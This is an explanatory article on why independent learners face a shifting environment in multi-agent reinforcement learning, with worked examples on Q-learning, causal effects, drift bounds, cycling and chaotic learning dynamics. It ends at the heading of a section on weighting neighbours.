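# Non-stationarity when many agents learn at once, and weighting neighbours by their causal influence

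## Background: learning from reward, games with many learners, and causal effects

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in one shared environment. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a car in a traffic simulation or a unit in a battle game. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) lists charging electric vehicles and patrolling Los Angeles airport among the applications of multi-agent systems.

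In such a system, the best choice for one agent depends on what the others do, and in a large group no agent can respond to every other agent separately. One line of work therefore lets the focal agent (the one whose learning is being studied) respond to an average of its neighbours, meaning the agents that directly affect it or that it can observe. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting each neighbour in that average by an estimate of its causal effect on the focal agent. The method combines Q-learning, an algorithm for single learners, with ideas from game theory and the statistics of cause and effect.

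### One learner

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is the situation the agent is in, the action is what it does there, and the reward is a number it receives as a result. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy that brings the most reward over time.

Suppose a delivery car makes the same trip every day. At a junction, it can take the main road to the depot for a reward of 5, or turn into a side street for no immediate reward. From the side street, it can drive on to the depot for a reward of 10, or return to the junction for no reward. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so in this example each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor of 0.9.

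The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action and acts as well as it can from then on. Driving on from the side street has a Q-value of 10. Turning into the side street has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the main road has a Q-value of 5. An agent that knows these values only has to take the action with the highest one in each state.

Q-learning estimates the numbers from experience, without any map of the roads. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the full convergence proof for the algorithm, which Watkins had introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one entry:

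Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, the maximum is over all actions b available in s′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one in the table.

Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. On the first trip the car takes the side street. The entry for turning into it stays at 0, because the entries for the next step are still 0, and the entry for driving on rises to 5. Each update passes the value of reaching the depot back by only one step, so the entry for turning first rises on the second trip by the same route, to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. It reaches 4.5 on the third trip and approaches 9 with more trips.

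Suppose instead that the car takes the main road on the second trip. That entry becomes 2.5 while the side street stays at 0. A car that always picks the highest entry will now keep using the main road and never find the better route. Q-learning therefore needs exploration, and the theorem of Watkins and Dayan requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The rewards must also be bounded, and the learning rates must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Under these conditions the table converges to the true Q-values with probability 1.

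The theorem also requires the average reward for an action in a state, and the probability of each next state, to stay the same throughout learning. The reason lies in the original argument, which Regehr and Ayoub (2021) rework in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*. Watkins and Dayan imagine each step of experience written on a card. The growing deck defines an artificial decision problem, and the Q-learning table at any moment holds exactly the best values for that problem. Because all the cards describe the same world, the rewards and transitions in the artificial problem approach the real ones as the deck grows, so the table approaches the real Q-values.

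The theorem also applies only when the Q-values are stored in a look-up table. Watkins and Dayan note that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations, and the methods for large groups of agents mostly use neural networks.

A common way to keep an agent exploring is the Boltzmann policy, which picks each action with a probability that grows with its Q-value:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / T) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / T)

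The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b, and T is the exploration rate. With the true values of 9 and 5 at the junction, the car takes the side street 52% of the time at T = 40, 73% at T = 4, and 98% at T = 1. As T approaches zero, the probability that the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value approaches 1. For any T above zero, every action has some chance of being chosen.

Many papers write β for 1/T. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) writes the exponent as −βQ, which, taken literally, would make the worst action the most likely. Ma and colleagues, who build on that work, use a plus sign.

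### Several learners

A second car now uses the same roads, and each trip is simplified to a single choice of road. The main road gives a car a reward of 5 whatever the other car does. The side street gives 9 to a car that has it to itself, but only 2 to each car if both take it. The best road for one car now depends on the other car's choice, because the reward depends on the joint action, the list of the actions that all agents take at one step.

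The general model for such situations is the stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a discount factor, a transition function, and a reward function for each agent. Given the current state and the joint action, the transition function gives the probability of each next state, and the reward functions give each agent's reward. With only one agent, the model reduces to the setting in which Watkins and Dayan proved convergence. Ma and colleagues write each agent's reward as a function of the state and its own action alone, so other agents affect its reward only through the states they help to bring about.

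Since no agent controls the joint action, an agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others. Its best response is the policy that earns it the most given those policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that such an equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many states and actions and future rewards are discounted, but that there may be more than one.

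The two cars have three equilibria. In two of them, one car takes the side street and earns 9 while the other takes the main road and earns 5. In the third, each car takes the side street at random with probability 4/7. The side street then gives an average reward of 9 × 3/7 + 2 × 4/7 = 5, the same as the main road, so neither car can do better by changing its own probability. But each car now earns only 5 on average, and the pair earns 10 instead of 14. A group of learners that reaches an equilibrium may therefore earn less in total than it could.

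Agents that keep exploring never play exact best responses, so *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses the quantal response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, every agent plays the Boltzmann policy for the rewards its actions earn given the other agents' policies. As all exploration rates go to zero, the quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

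The simplest way for an agent to learn in a game is to run Q-learning and treat all other agents as part of the environment. Such an agent is called an independent learner. Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, contrast independent learners with joint-action learners, which estimate the value of joint actions. In the road game, a joint-action learner keeps separate entries for the side street with and without the other car, and these settle at 2 and 9. An independent learner keeps one entry for the side street. If car B goes there on a third of all days, car A's entry settles around 9 − 7/3, or about 6.7. That value is correct only while B keeps to that habit, and B may change it because B is learning too.

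### Causes and correlations

Weighting a neighbour by its influence requires a definition of influence. Correlation can mislead badly as a measure, though it is appealing because it needs only records of what the agents did.

Suppose two drivers, A and B, approach a crossing from opposite directions and cannot see each other. The light is red half the time, and each driver brakes with probability 0.9 when it is red and 0.1 when it is green. When A brakes, the light is red in 90% of cases, so B brakes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. When A does not brake, B brakes with probability 0.18. Their braking is strongly correlated, even though A has no influence on B, because both respond to the same light.

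Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, states the general principle: nobody can establish a causal claim from associations alone, and behind every causal conclusion lies some causal assumption. A structural causal model is a way of writing such assumptions down. It contains background variables, which the model leaves unexplained, together with a probability distribution over them. For every other variable it contains a function that fixes its value from its direct causes and the background. For the crossing the model is:

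Light = f_L(U_L)
A = f_A(Light, U_A)
B = f_B(Light, U_B)

The U terms are independent and stand for everything else, such as a driver's mood or attention. Importantly, A does not appear in the function for B.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value while leaving the rest of the system as it was. Pearl writes this as do(x). To work out its result, one deletes the function for that variable, puts the constant in its place and keeps all the other functions. Under do(A = brake) the second line becomes A = brake. The light is still red half the time, so B brakes with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Under do(A = go) the answer is also 0.5. The average causal effect is the difference between two such expectations,

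E[Y | do(x′)] − E[Y | do(x)],

where Y is the outcome and x′ and x are the two settings. Here it is zero.

Now let B drive directly behind A, and suppose that on a green light B brakes with probability 0.8 if A does and 0.1 if A does not. On red, B still brakes with probability 0.9 either way. The effect is now real, but the correlation exaggerates it:

| Situation | B brakes if A brakes | B brakes if A does not | Difference |
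|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, observed | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Opposite directions, intervention on A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B behind A, observed | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| B behind A, intervention on A | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The surest way to learn the figures for interventions is to make A brake at random moments. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain how to recover them from observation when that is impossible. The analyst compares cases with and without the action within each value of the common cause, then averages the differences, weighting each by how often that value occurs overall. The difference is 0 on red and 0.7 on green, and each colour comes up half the time, so the average is 0.35. The method requires that the analyst has recorded every common cause and that both actions sometimes occur under each of their values. An analyst who had not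 recorded the light would get 0.71 instead.

The do operator also assumes what Wang and colleagues call autonomy, meaning that changing one function leaves the others unchanged. They warn that this does not always hold in real systems, for example when a treatment changes how a patient acts. It can also fail when agents learn. If A brakes for no reason often enough, B may stop reacting to A's brake lights, and f_B then differs from the function in the model.

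### Measuring a change in a policy

The average causal effect suits outcomes that are numbers. When the outcome is a policy, an intervention shifts a whole set of probabilities, and Ma and colleagues measure the shift with the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

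Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then KL(P, Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51. Swapping the coins gives about 0.37, so the KL divergence is not a true distance, and the order of the policies matters. It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen under P, but this cannot occur between two Boltzmann policies with exploration rates above zero.

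Unlike the average causal effect, the KL divergence also doesn't show whether an intervention makes an action more or less likely. If a driver brakes half the time, the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is 0.51 whether an intervention raises that to 90% or lowers it to 10%.

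## Why each learner's environment keeps changing

In the road game, car A's entry of about 6.7 for the side street was right only while car B went there on a third of days. If B starts taking it on two thirds of days, A's average reward there drops to 9 − 7 × 2/3, or about 4.3, and the main road, with its sure reward of 5, becomes the better choice.

The same thing can happen in any stochastic game. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the game's transition function, where a is the focal agent's action and b is the list of all the other agents' actions. An independent learner records s, a and s′ but ignores b, so the transition rule it faces is an average over b:

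P_focal(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum runs over every possible b, and μ(b | s) is the probability that the others take those actions in state s. If the others choose independently of one another, μ is the product of their policies. The focal agent's average reward works the same way:

r_focal(s, a) = Σ μ(b | s) R(s, a, b)

P and R stay fixed for the whole game. But μ changes whenever one of the other agents learns something, and P_focal and r_focal usually change with it.

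Suppose the focal car hits a traffic jam on the main road with probability 0.6 if the other car is also on it and 0.1 if not. While the other car takes the main road half the time, the focal car's probability of hitting a jam there is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Once the other car takes it only one day in ten, the probability falls to 0.15.

*Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022) treats each player as facing its own single-agent problem in each round, with its own transitions and losses, and relates changes in that problem to changes in the players' policies. The convergence theorem for Q-learning applies to a single fixed problem of this kind. An independent learner among other learners faces a slightly different problem each time one of them updates. Its expected total reward can therefore change even when its own policy does not, as Lin,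 Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*.

Sometimes only one of the two rules changes. In the model that Ma and colleagues use, the reward rule is fixed and only the transitions change. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) also covers the opposite case. It defines an agent's influence as how much the agent can alter the transition probabilities by changing its policy. If the other agent's influence is zero, the transitions are fixed and only the rewards change.

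### How far the rules can move

The size of the drift has a simple limit. For each other agent, take the absolute change in the probability of each of its actions in state s, and add these up. Call the result Δ for that agent. Then

Σ | P′_focal(s′ | s, a) − P_focal(s′ | s, a) | ≤ Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

where the left side sums over all next states s′, P′_focal is the rule after the others have learned, and n is the number of other agents.

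The change in P_focal is the sum over b of (μ′(b | s) − μ(b | s)) P(s′ | s, a, b). For each b, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b) add up to 1 over s′, so the total change in P_focal can't exceed the total change in μ. To bound the change in μ, we can switch the other agents to their new policies one at a time. Each switch changes μ by exactly that agent's Δ, because the probabilities of the remaining agents' actions also add up to 1. The total change in μ is therefore at most the sum of the agents' Δs.

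Suppose there are 99 other agents and each has Δ = 0.01, which an agent can reach by moving 0.005 of probability from one action to another. That change would be hard to notice in any one agent, but together the 99 changes can shift the focal agent's transition rule by up to 0.99. The largest possible shift is 2, when the old and new rules never lead to the same next state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward for an action can change by at most half the sum of the Δs, which is 0.495 here.

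This is an upper bound, and the true drift can be far below it. The drift comes close to the bound if 99 drivers who never stopped on a narrow road each start stopping there 0.5% of the time, and one stopped car blocks the road. The chance that the road is clear then falls from 1 to 0.995⁹⁹, or about 0.61, so the summed change in the probabilities of clear and blocked is 0.78. But if the 99 drivers instead go from turning left at a junction 50% of the time to 50.5%, μ as a whole moves by only about 0.08, even though every Δ is still 0.01. P_focal can't move by more than that, however the turns affect traffic. The change in μ is small because the average number of cars turning left rises by only half a car, while the number already varies by about five from one step to the next.

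The drift is also smaller if the others have little effect on the focal agent, or if their changes cancel out. If one driver leaves the main road while another joins it, the focal car may face the same traffic as before.

*LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) gives an upper bound of the same additive kind on the effect that a group of changing agents has on the others. The bound depends on how large the other agents' rewards can get and on the sum of the KL divergences between the changing agents' old and new policies. The paper concludes that small individual changes can add up to serious instability for others. The narrow road example shows that this is possible, but an upper bound can't show that it happens in a given system.

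Small changes in transitions also matter more to an agent that looks far ahead, because one altered step changes which states follow. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) represents this effect with the constant γδ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and δ measures how strongly a single player's policy can affect the transitions. The constant is 9δ when γ = 0.9 and 99δ when γ = 0.99.

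### Learning from a partner who no longer exists

Suppose the focal agent and a partner each choose A or B, and the focal agent earns 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. The partner plays A with probability 0.8 at first and 0.3 after learning. The change in its policy, summed over both actions, is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so under the bound the average reward for an action can move by at most 0.5. The focal agent's average reward for A falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and its average reward for B rises from 0.2 to 0.7, so both move by the full 0.5 and the better action changes from A to B.

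| Experience the estimate rests on | Value of A | Value of B | Action that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old partner only | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
| New partner only | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| Both in equal parts | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |

The last row shows estimates that can result from a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which a learner draws training samples at random. Learners with neural networks use one because successive experiences are similar, and training on them in order makes learning unstable. But if half the samples for each action come from before the change, the focal agent will keep choosing A and earn 0.3 per step, when B would earn 0.7. The estimates of 0.55 and 0.45 are correct for a partner who plays A 55% of the time, but the agent has never had such a partner.

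The deck of experience cards from the Q-learning proof now holds cards from two different environments. Lin and colleagues call this policy drift, meaning that the recorded data do not come from one stable joint policy.

For B to look better, more than 60% of the samples must be new. With a buffer of 10,000 that drops its oldest entries first, the focal agent must gather more than 6,000 new samples before it switches, unless something corrects for the age of the old ones. The problem remains without a buffer. If the learning rate shrinks as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which satisfies the convergence theorem, each entry in this game is the average of all rewards for that action. After 1,000 tries of each action with the old partner, the agent needs more than 1,500 tries of each with the new one before it switches.

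An agent that stops exploring can do worse still. If it always takes the action with the higher entry, it keeps playing A, and the entry for A falls from 0.8 to about 0.3. The entry for B stays at 0.2 because the agent never tries B again. The agent will go on earning 0.3 indefinitely, even once old data no longer affects its estimate for A.

### What drift is not

A partner who plays A with probability 0.6 at every step makes the focal agent's rewards unpredictable, but the Q-values stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues say that single-agent algorithms are enough if the other agents act randomly but do not learn. The focal agent cannot tell from a single reward of 0 whether its partner's policy has changed, so it needs a run of results. If it plays A, five misses in a row have a probability of 0.0003 with the old partner above and 0.17 with the new one.

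A partner that explores at a constant rate only adds randomness, but that randomness can make good actions look bad. Claus and Boutilier show this with a game in which two agents share every reward and each has three actions. They earn 10 if both take the first or both take the third, and 2 if both take the second. If one takes the first and the other the third, they receive a penalty. All other combinations earn 0. With a penalty of 100 and a partner that picks at random, the first action earns (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30 on average and the second earns 0.67. Both agents therefore come to prefer the second, and they almost always end up with 2 instead of 10.

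If the partner's exploration rate falls over time, its policy changes even when it learns nothing new, so the focal agent's environment really does drift. A Boltzmann partner with fixed Q-values of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B plays A 65% of the time at an exploration rate of 1, and 99.8% at a rate of 0.1. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) lists non-stationarity, randomness and the other agents' exploration as separate reasons why independent learners fail to coordinate.

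A hidden part of the state can look even more like drift. Suppose the partner always plays A when a light is green and B when it is red, and the light changes every hundred steps. A focal agent that can't see the light gets a reward of 1 for playing A for a hundred steps, then 0 for the next hundred. The partner seems to keep changing its policy, but the policy is fixed. The remedy also differs from the one for real drift, since the focal agent only has to remember whether its last action matched the partner's.

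Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, found evidence that hidden information can matter more than drift. In one of their games, two agents each have to reach a landmark that only the other agent can identify. Independent learners did worse than methods with centralised training, except for a version of deep Q-learning with memory, which did about as well. In Pong, where both players see everything, plain independent deep Q-learning won more than half its games, and only a method that models the opponent did slightly better. Lee and colleagues suggest that a good Pong player may play much the same way whatever its opponent does, so the opponent's learning would cause little drift that matters. But in a chase with three predators and one prey, where agents have both allies and enemies,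 independent learners did well individually but failed to cooperate.

In principle, drift can be treated as hidden state. If the focal agent could see every other agent's Q-table, exploration rate and learning rate, the rules for what happens next would be fixed again, because Q-learning is a fixed procedure. But no agent could learn with a state that large, and in most systems it can't access that information.

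### The focal agent's own learning comes back to it

The focal agent's own learning also causes the others to change, because their rewards depend on its actions. In the road game, suppose car A goes from using the side street on a third of days to two thirds. Car B's average reward on the side street then drops from about 6.7 to 4.3, below the main road's 5. B learns to stay on the main road, and A's average reward on the side street rises towards 9. A's earlier choices have therefore improved its own environment.

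This breaks the Markov property as well as stationarity. A process has the Markov property if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and the single-agent proofs rely on it. For example, two copies of car A might be on the same road on the same day, both about to turn into the side street. One has spent the past month there and the other has spent it on the main road. The first will probably have the street to itself, and the second will probably meet B. The expected reward therefore depends on the history as well as on the current state and action.

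The loop can settle, cycle or become chaotic, and settling is not always a good sign. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports a case study in which agents that adapted to each other learned brittle conventions, which failed with partners that did not adapt. The same models learned more robust behaviour when the task required it, so the paper attributes the brittleness to the design of the tasks, not the learning method.

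### How researchers came to the idea

An early study of the problem is *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (Tan, 1993), in which Q-learning hunters chased randomly moving prey on a grid. In one task, a capture needed two hunters at or next to the prey. Independent hunters learned to run straight at the nearest prey, which worked only when they happened to chase the same one, and their performance fluctuated noticeably during training. Hunters that could also see their partner's position learned more slowly at first, because they had many more states to learn about, but soon overtook the independent ones.

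Tan's explanation was that independent hunters ignore each other and can't tell whether a partner is near or far away, which is a problem of hidden state. The hunters that could see their partner did well, even though they were also learning alongside another learner. So the experiment shows that independent learning can fail, but not that drift was the cause.

Claus and Boutilier wrote in 1998 that an agent learning among other learners is "learning in a nonstationary environment", so its Q-values may not converge. They added that Q-learning can still work if every agent's strategy eventually settles, and they tested this on a version of the matching game in which both agents earn 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. With exploration that fell over time, independent learners quickly learned to coordinate, settling on each of the two matching pairs in about half of the trials. Joint-action learners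 did only slightly better than independent learners. Learning can therefore succeed despite drift, at least in a small game where both agents gain from the same outcome.

*The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* (Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat, 2011) gives formal conditions under which other learners make the environment non-Markovian for an independent learner. Two of its concepts are divergent learning paths and whether an agent can observe the effects of the others' actions. The two copies of car A illustrate both, because their different histories lead B to learn different things and A can't see what B has learned.

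### One learning router and two

Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents*, tried to show the drift directly in a simulated computer network of 11 routers, where one user requests data from one source. A learning router repeatedly picks one of two neighbouring routers to forward requests to. Its reward is the negative of the average round-trip time, minus 4 seconds for every packet that had to be resent.

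In the first run, only router N3 was learning. It chose between N6 and N9, and all other routers already knew the best next step. In the second run, N9 was also learning to choose between two neighbours. N3's total reward per training episode was lower and fluctuated more in the second run. Tayeen and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which N9's choices affect the delays that N3 measures, and the number of requests that N3 sends to N9 affects what N9 experiences.

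The result fits the theory, but the two runs differ both in whether N9 was learning and in how well it chose. In the first run N9 always made the best choice, while in the second it was exploring and still had much to learn. Poor choices by N9 would lower N3's reward even if N9's policy never changed. Separating the two effects would require a third run in which N9 follows a fixed policy that makes equally poor choices. The extra fluctuation is better evidence of drift than the lower reward, though a fixed but random policy might cause some of it too.

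Tayeen and colleagues also trained the learning routers with and without a replay buffer. With the buffer, N3's reward varied less from episode to episode but did not rise during training. They conclude that the buffer delays the response to sudden changes. The same delay occurs in the matching game.

A larger test put learning agents in four routers. A simple rule that always takes the route with the shortest delay, and switches only when that route fails, delivered 10% to 36% more data than the agents. The gap can't be attributed to drift alone, because the agents also saw only their own part of the network and often had to make their next choice before the reward for the last one arrived.

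## How moving targets break convergence, and what more agents do to it

Drift does the most damage when agents have opposing goals. In matching pennies, agents A and B each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the two match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose A starts by showing heads 80% of the time while B shows heads half the time. Tails earns B more than heads, so B learns to show tails. Tails then becomes the better choice for A, and once A has switched, B does better with heads. A then returns to heads, and the cycle repeats.

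### Circles, cycles and chaos

To study such chases, theorists usually remove the sampling noise. At every step each agent updates the values of all its actions, using the average reward each action would earn against the others' current policies, and then plays the Boltzmann policy. If the steps are very small, the probability xᵢ of action i changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ rᵢ − r̄ + T ( Σ xⱼ ln xⱼ − ln xᵢ ) ]

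where rᵢ is the average reward for action i, r̄ is the agent's average reward under its current policy, and T is the exploration rate. The difference rᵢ − r̄ raises the probability of actions that do better than average. The term with T pulls the policy back towards equal probabilities.

Let p and q be the probabilities that A and B show heads. With T = 0 the equations become

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)
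dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

and the product p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) never changes. It starts at 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04 if A shows heads 80% of the time and B 50%. The pair (p, q) then moves from (0.8, 0.5) through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) back to (0.8, 0.5), and repeats this forever. Both agents keep improving against the opponent they currently face, and neither gets any closer to the equilibrium.

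Over one full circle, both agents show heads exactly half the time, so judging by their average play, they would seem to have found the equilibrium. Averages can be even more misleading. Many learning rules guarantee "no regret", meaning that in the long run no agent would have done better by sticking to one fixed action. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) constructs no-regret learners that end up playing only strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other agents do.

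The circle in matching pennies depends on the starting point, and a small push moves the agents onto a neighbouring circle. Other games have a limit cycle, a single loop that attracts learners from many starting points. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, simulated a case with three agents in a ring, where each agent's reward depends on its own action and that of the agent behind it:

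| | Agent behind plays 1 | Agent behind plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Play 2 | 8.5 | 0 |

Each agent does best when its action differs from that of the agent behind it. With three agents in a ring and only two actions, at least one agent always matches its predecessor. When that agent switches, it matches the next one along, so the match moves round the ring. At low exploration rates, the simulated agents settled into a limit cycle near the edge of the policy space, where each agent chooses the same action almost every time for long stretches. At higher rates, they reached a fixed point from every starting point.

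When learning is chaotic, the agents neither settle nor repeat themselves, and two runs that start almost identically soon look unrelated. This can happen with only two agents. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, is a zero-sum game: the players' rewards always add up to zero. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found in 2002 that learning becomes chaotic if a tie instead gives one player 0.01 and the other −0.05.

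### Where learning does settle

In matching pennies, a little exploration is enough to make the agents converge. When T is above zero, the product p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) grows toward its maximum of 1/16, where both agents show heads half the time, so their strategies spiral into the equilibrium instead of circling it. The same holds for any two-player zero-sum game and for networks in which every linked pair plays a zero-sum game. Hussain and colleagues show that Q-learning in these networks converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium for any positive exploration rates.

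Learning also settles in potential games, which *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) describes as models of cooperation. In a potential game, a single function of the joint action, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. In the road game, the potential is 0 if both cars take the main road, 4 if only one takes the side street, and 1 if both do. A car that leaves the main road for an empty side street gains 9 − 5 = 4, and the potential rises from 0 to 4. A car that joins the other in the side street loses 3, and the potential falls from 4 to 1.

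Each car's improvement raises the same number, the potential, so the cars' policies can't cycle. With exploration, the quantity that rises is the average potential plus T times the entropy of each car's policy, summed over the cars. The entropy, −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ, is largest when all actions are equally likely. The equilibrium the cars reach depends on their starting policies. At low exploration rates, the first car to favour the side street usually keeps it.

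Both guarantees rely on the structure of the rewards, and no learning rule can do without some restriction of this kind. Leonte and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell, which shows that no learning rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game if its updates do not depend on the other agents' payoffs. Most independent learners use such rules. In 2023, Milionis and colleagues extended the result to approximate Nash equilibria for a wide class of rules.

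### Random games with many players

Most games are neither zero-sum nor potential games. To study learning in a typical game, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, drew the payoffs at random, held them fixed, and let p players learn. Each player has N actions, and its payoff depends on the actions of all p players.

The learning rule has two parameters. The memory loss α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast a player forgets old payoffs. The intensity of choice β sets how strongly a player favours actions that have done well. If Qᵢ is a player's score for action i, and Πᵢ is the average payoff of that action against the others' current policies, then

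Qᵢ ← (1 − α) Qᵢ + Πᵢ

The player then multiplies each score by β and applies the Boltzmann policy to the results. This is the smooth version of Q-learning above with scores 1/α times larger, so the exploration rate T is α/β. A payoff loses half its weight in about 7 rounds when α = 0.1 and in about 69 rounds when α = 0.01.

A third parameter, Γ, describes how closely the players' interests align. The correlation between two players' payoffs for the same outcome is Γ/(p − 1). At Γ = −1 the players' payoffs for each outcome add up to zero, at Γ = 0 they are unrelated, and at Γ = p − 1 all players receive the same payoff.

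The main example has three players with 20 actions each, β = 0.05 and Γ = −0.5, so any two players' payoffs have a correlation of −0.25. With α = 0.1, the players quickly reached a fixed point. With smaller α, Sanders and colleagues found limit cycles, then chaos confined to a few dimensions, and then chaos in many dimensions. In that last case, the probability that a player chose a given action could vary over time by a factor of 10²⁰, so a player could favour an action for a long stretch and then almost never choose it.

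It is hard to tell from part of a run whether such learners will converge. In the chaotic regime, the players' total payoff had both calm and turbulent periods, so a calm period did not mean that learning had settled. In another run, with α = 0.01 and Γ = 0.1, play looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly converged to a fixed point.

#### Why more players make it worse

Simulation is only practical for small games, because a game with ten players and ten actions each already has 10¹¹ payoffs. Sanders and colleagues therefore used methods from statistical physics to find the average behaviour over random games with very many actions. They looked for a fixed point of the averaged equations and checked whether small disturbances to it die out.

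For unrelated payoffs (Γ = 0), a short calculation gives the boundary. Rescale each player's probabilities so that they average 1, and let q be the average of their squares. If all actions are equally likely, q = 1, and q grows as the policy becomes more uneven. The more uneven the other players' policies are, the more the focal player's actions differ in average payoff. The variance of those payoffs is q^(p−1), with one factor of q for each other player. The Boltzmann rule turns that variance back into an uneven policy, and because all players are statistically alike, the unevenness has to reproduce itself:

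q = exp( (β/α)² q^(p−1) )

Now take logarithms and write y for q^(p−1). The condition becomes

(ln y) / y = (p − 1)(β/α)²

The left side is never larger than 1/e, so the equation has a solution only if

α/β ≥ √( e (p − 1) )

Below that value, every level of unevenness produces a greater one, so no fixed point exists. Sanders and colleagues show that a stable fixed point exists above it.

| Players | Smallest stable α/β at Γ = 0 |
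|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 4.95 |
| 101 | 16.5 |

For competitive games, with Γ between −1 and 0, the boundary approaches the same formula as the number of players grows. Any fixed ratio α/β therefore becomes unstable once there are enough players. A ratio of 10, for example, is stable for 37 players and unstable for 38. The stable region shrinks to nothing in this sense, but for any given number of players, enough exploration still restores a fixed point.

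Zero-sum payoffs also stop guaranteeing convergence when there are more than two players. With two players and Γ = −1, learning converges at any positive memory loss, but with three or more, Sanders and colleagues found chaos over a range of α/β even though the payoffs always add up to zero. The guarantee for networks still holds because each linked pair in the network plays its own zero-sum game.

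In games with Γ above 0, the usual problem at low α/β is many fixed points rather than chaos, and the one the players reach depends on where they start. Adding players also enlarges this region, but the evidence for that comes from simulations, because the analytical method fails for positive Γ.

#### How far the result reaches

Sanders and colleagues simulated games with two to five players, starting each game from 500 random points. Two-player games had 50 actions per player, but five-player games had only 4. The predicted boundary fitted well for two players. For five players it was consistently too far towards high α, so these games were more stable than the theory predicts. The two-player fit improved as the number of actions grew, which supports their view that the gap came from having so few actions.

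The chaos result also depends on how payoffs are scaled. Sanders and colleagues scale them so that an action's average payoff against opponents who choose at random has a standard deviation of 1, whatever the number of players. Averaging over more opponents evens payoffs out, so individual payoffs have to grow as players join. With three players and 20 actions each, a single payoff has a standard deviation of 20. If single payoffs kept a fixed size, the boundary would fall as players joined, because an agent's actions would earn nearly the same on average against many random opponents. The result therefore applies to groups in which the differences in average payoff between an agent's actions stay large as the group grows.

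Real tasks are also not drawn at random. In this model every player affects every other, but in most large groups an agent deals directly with only a few others.

### Neighbours count for more than numbers

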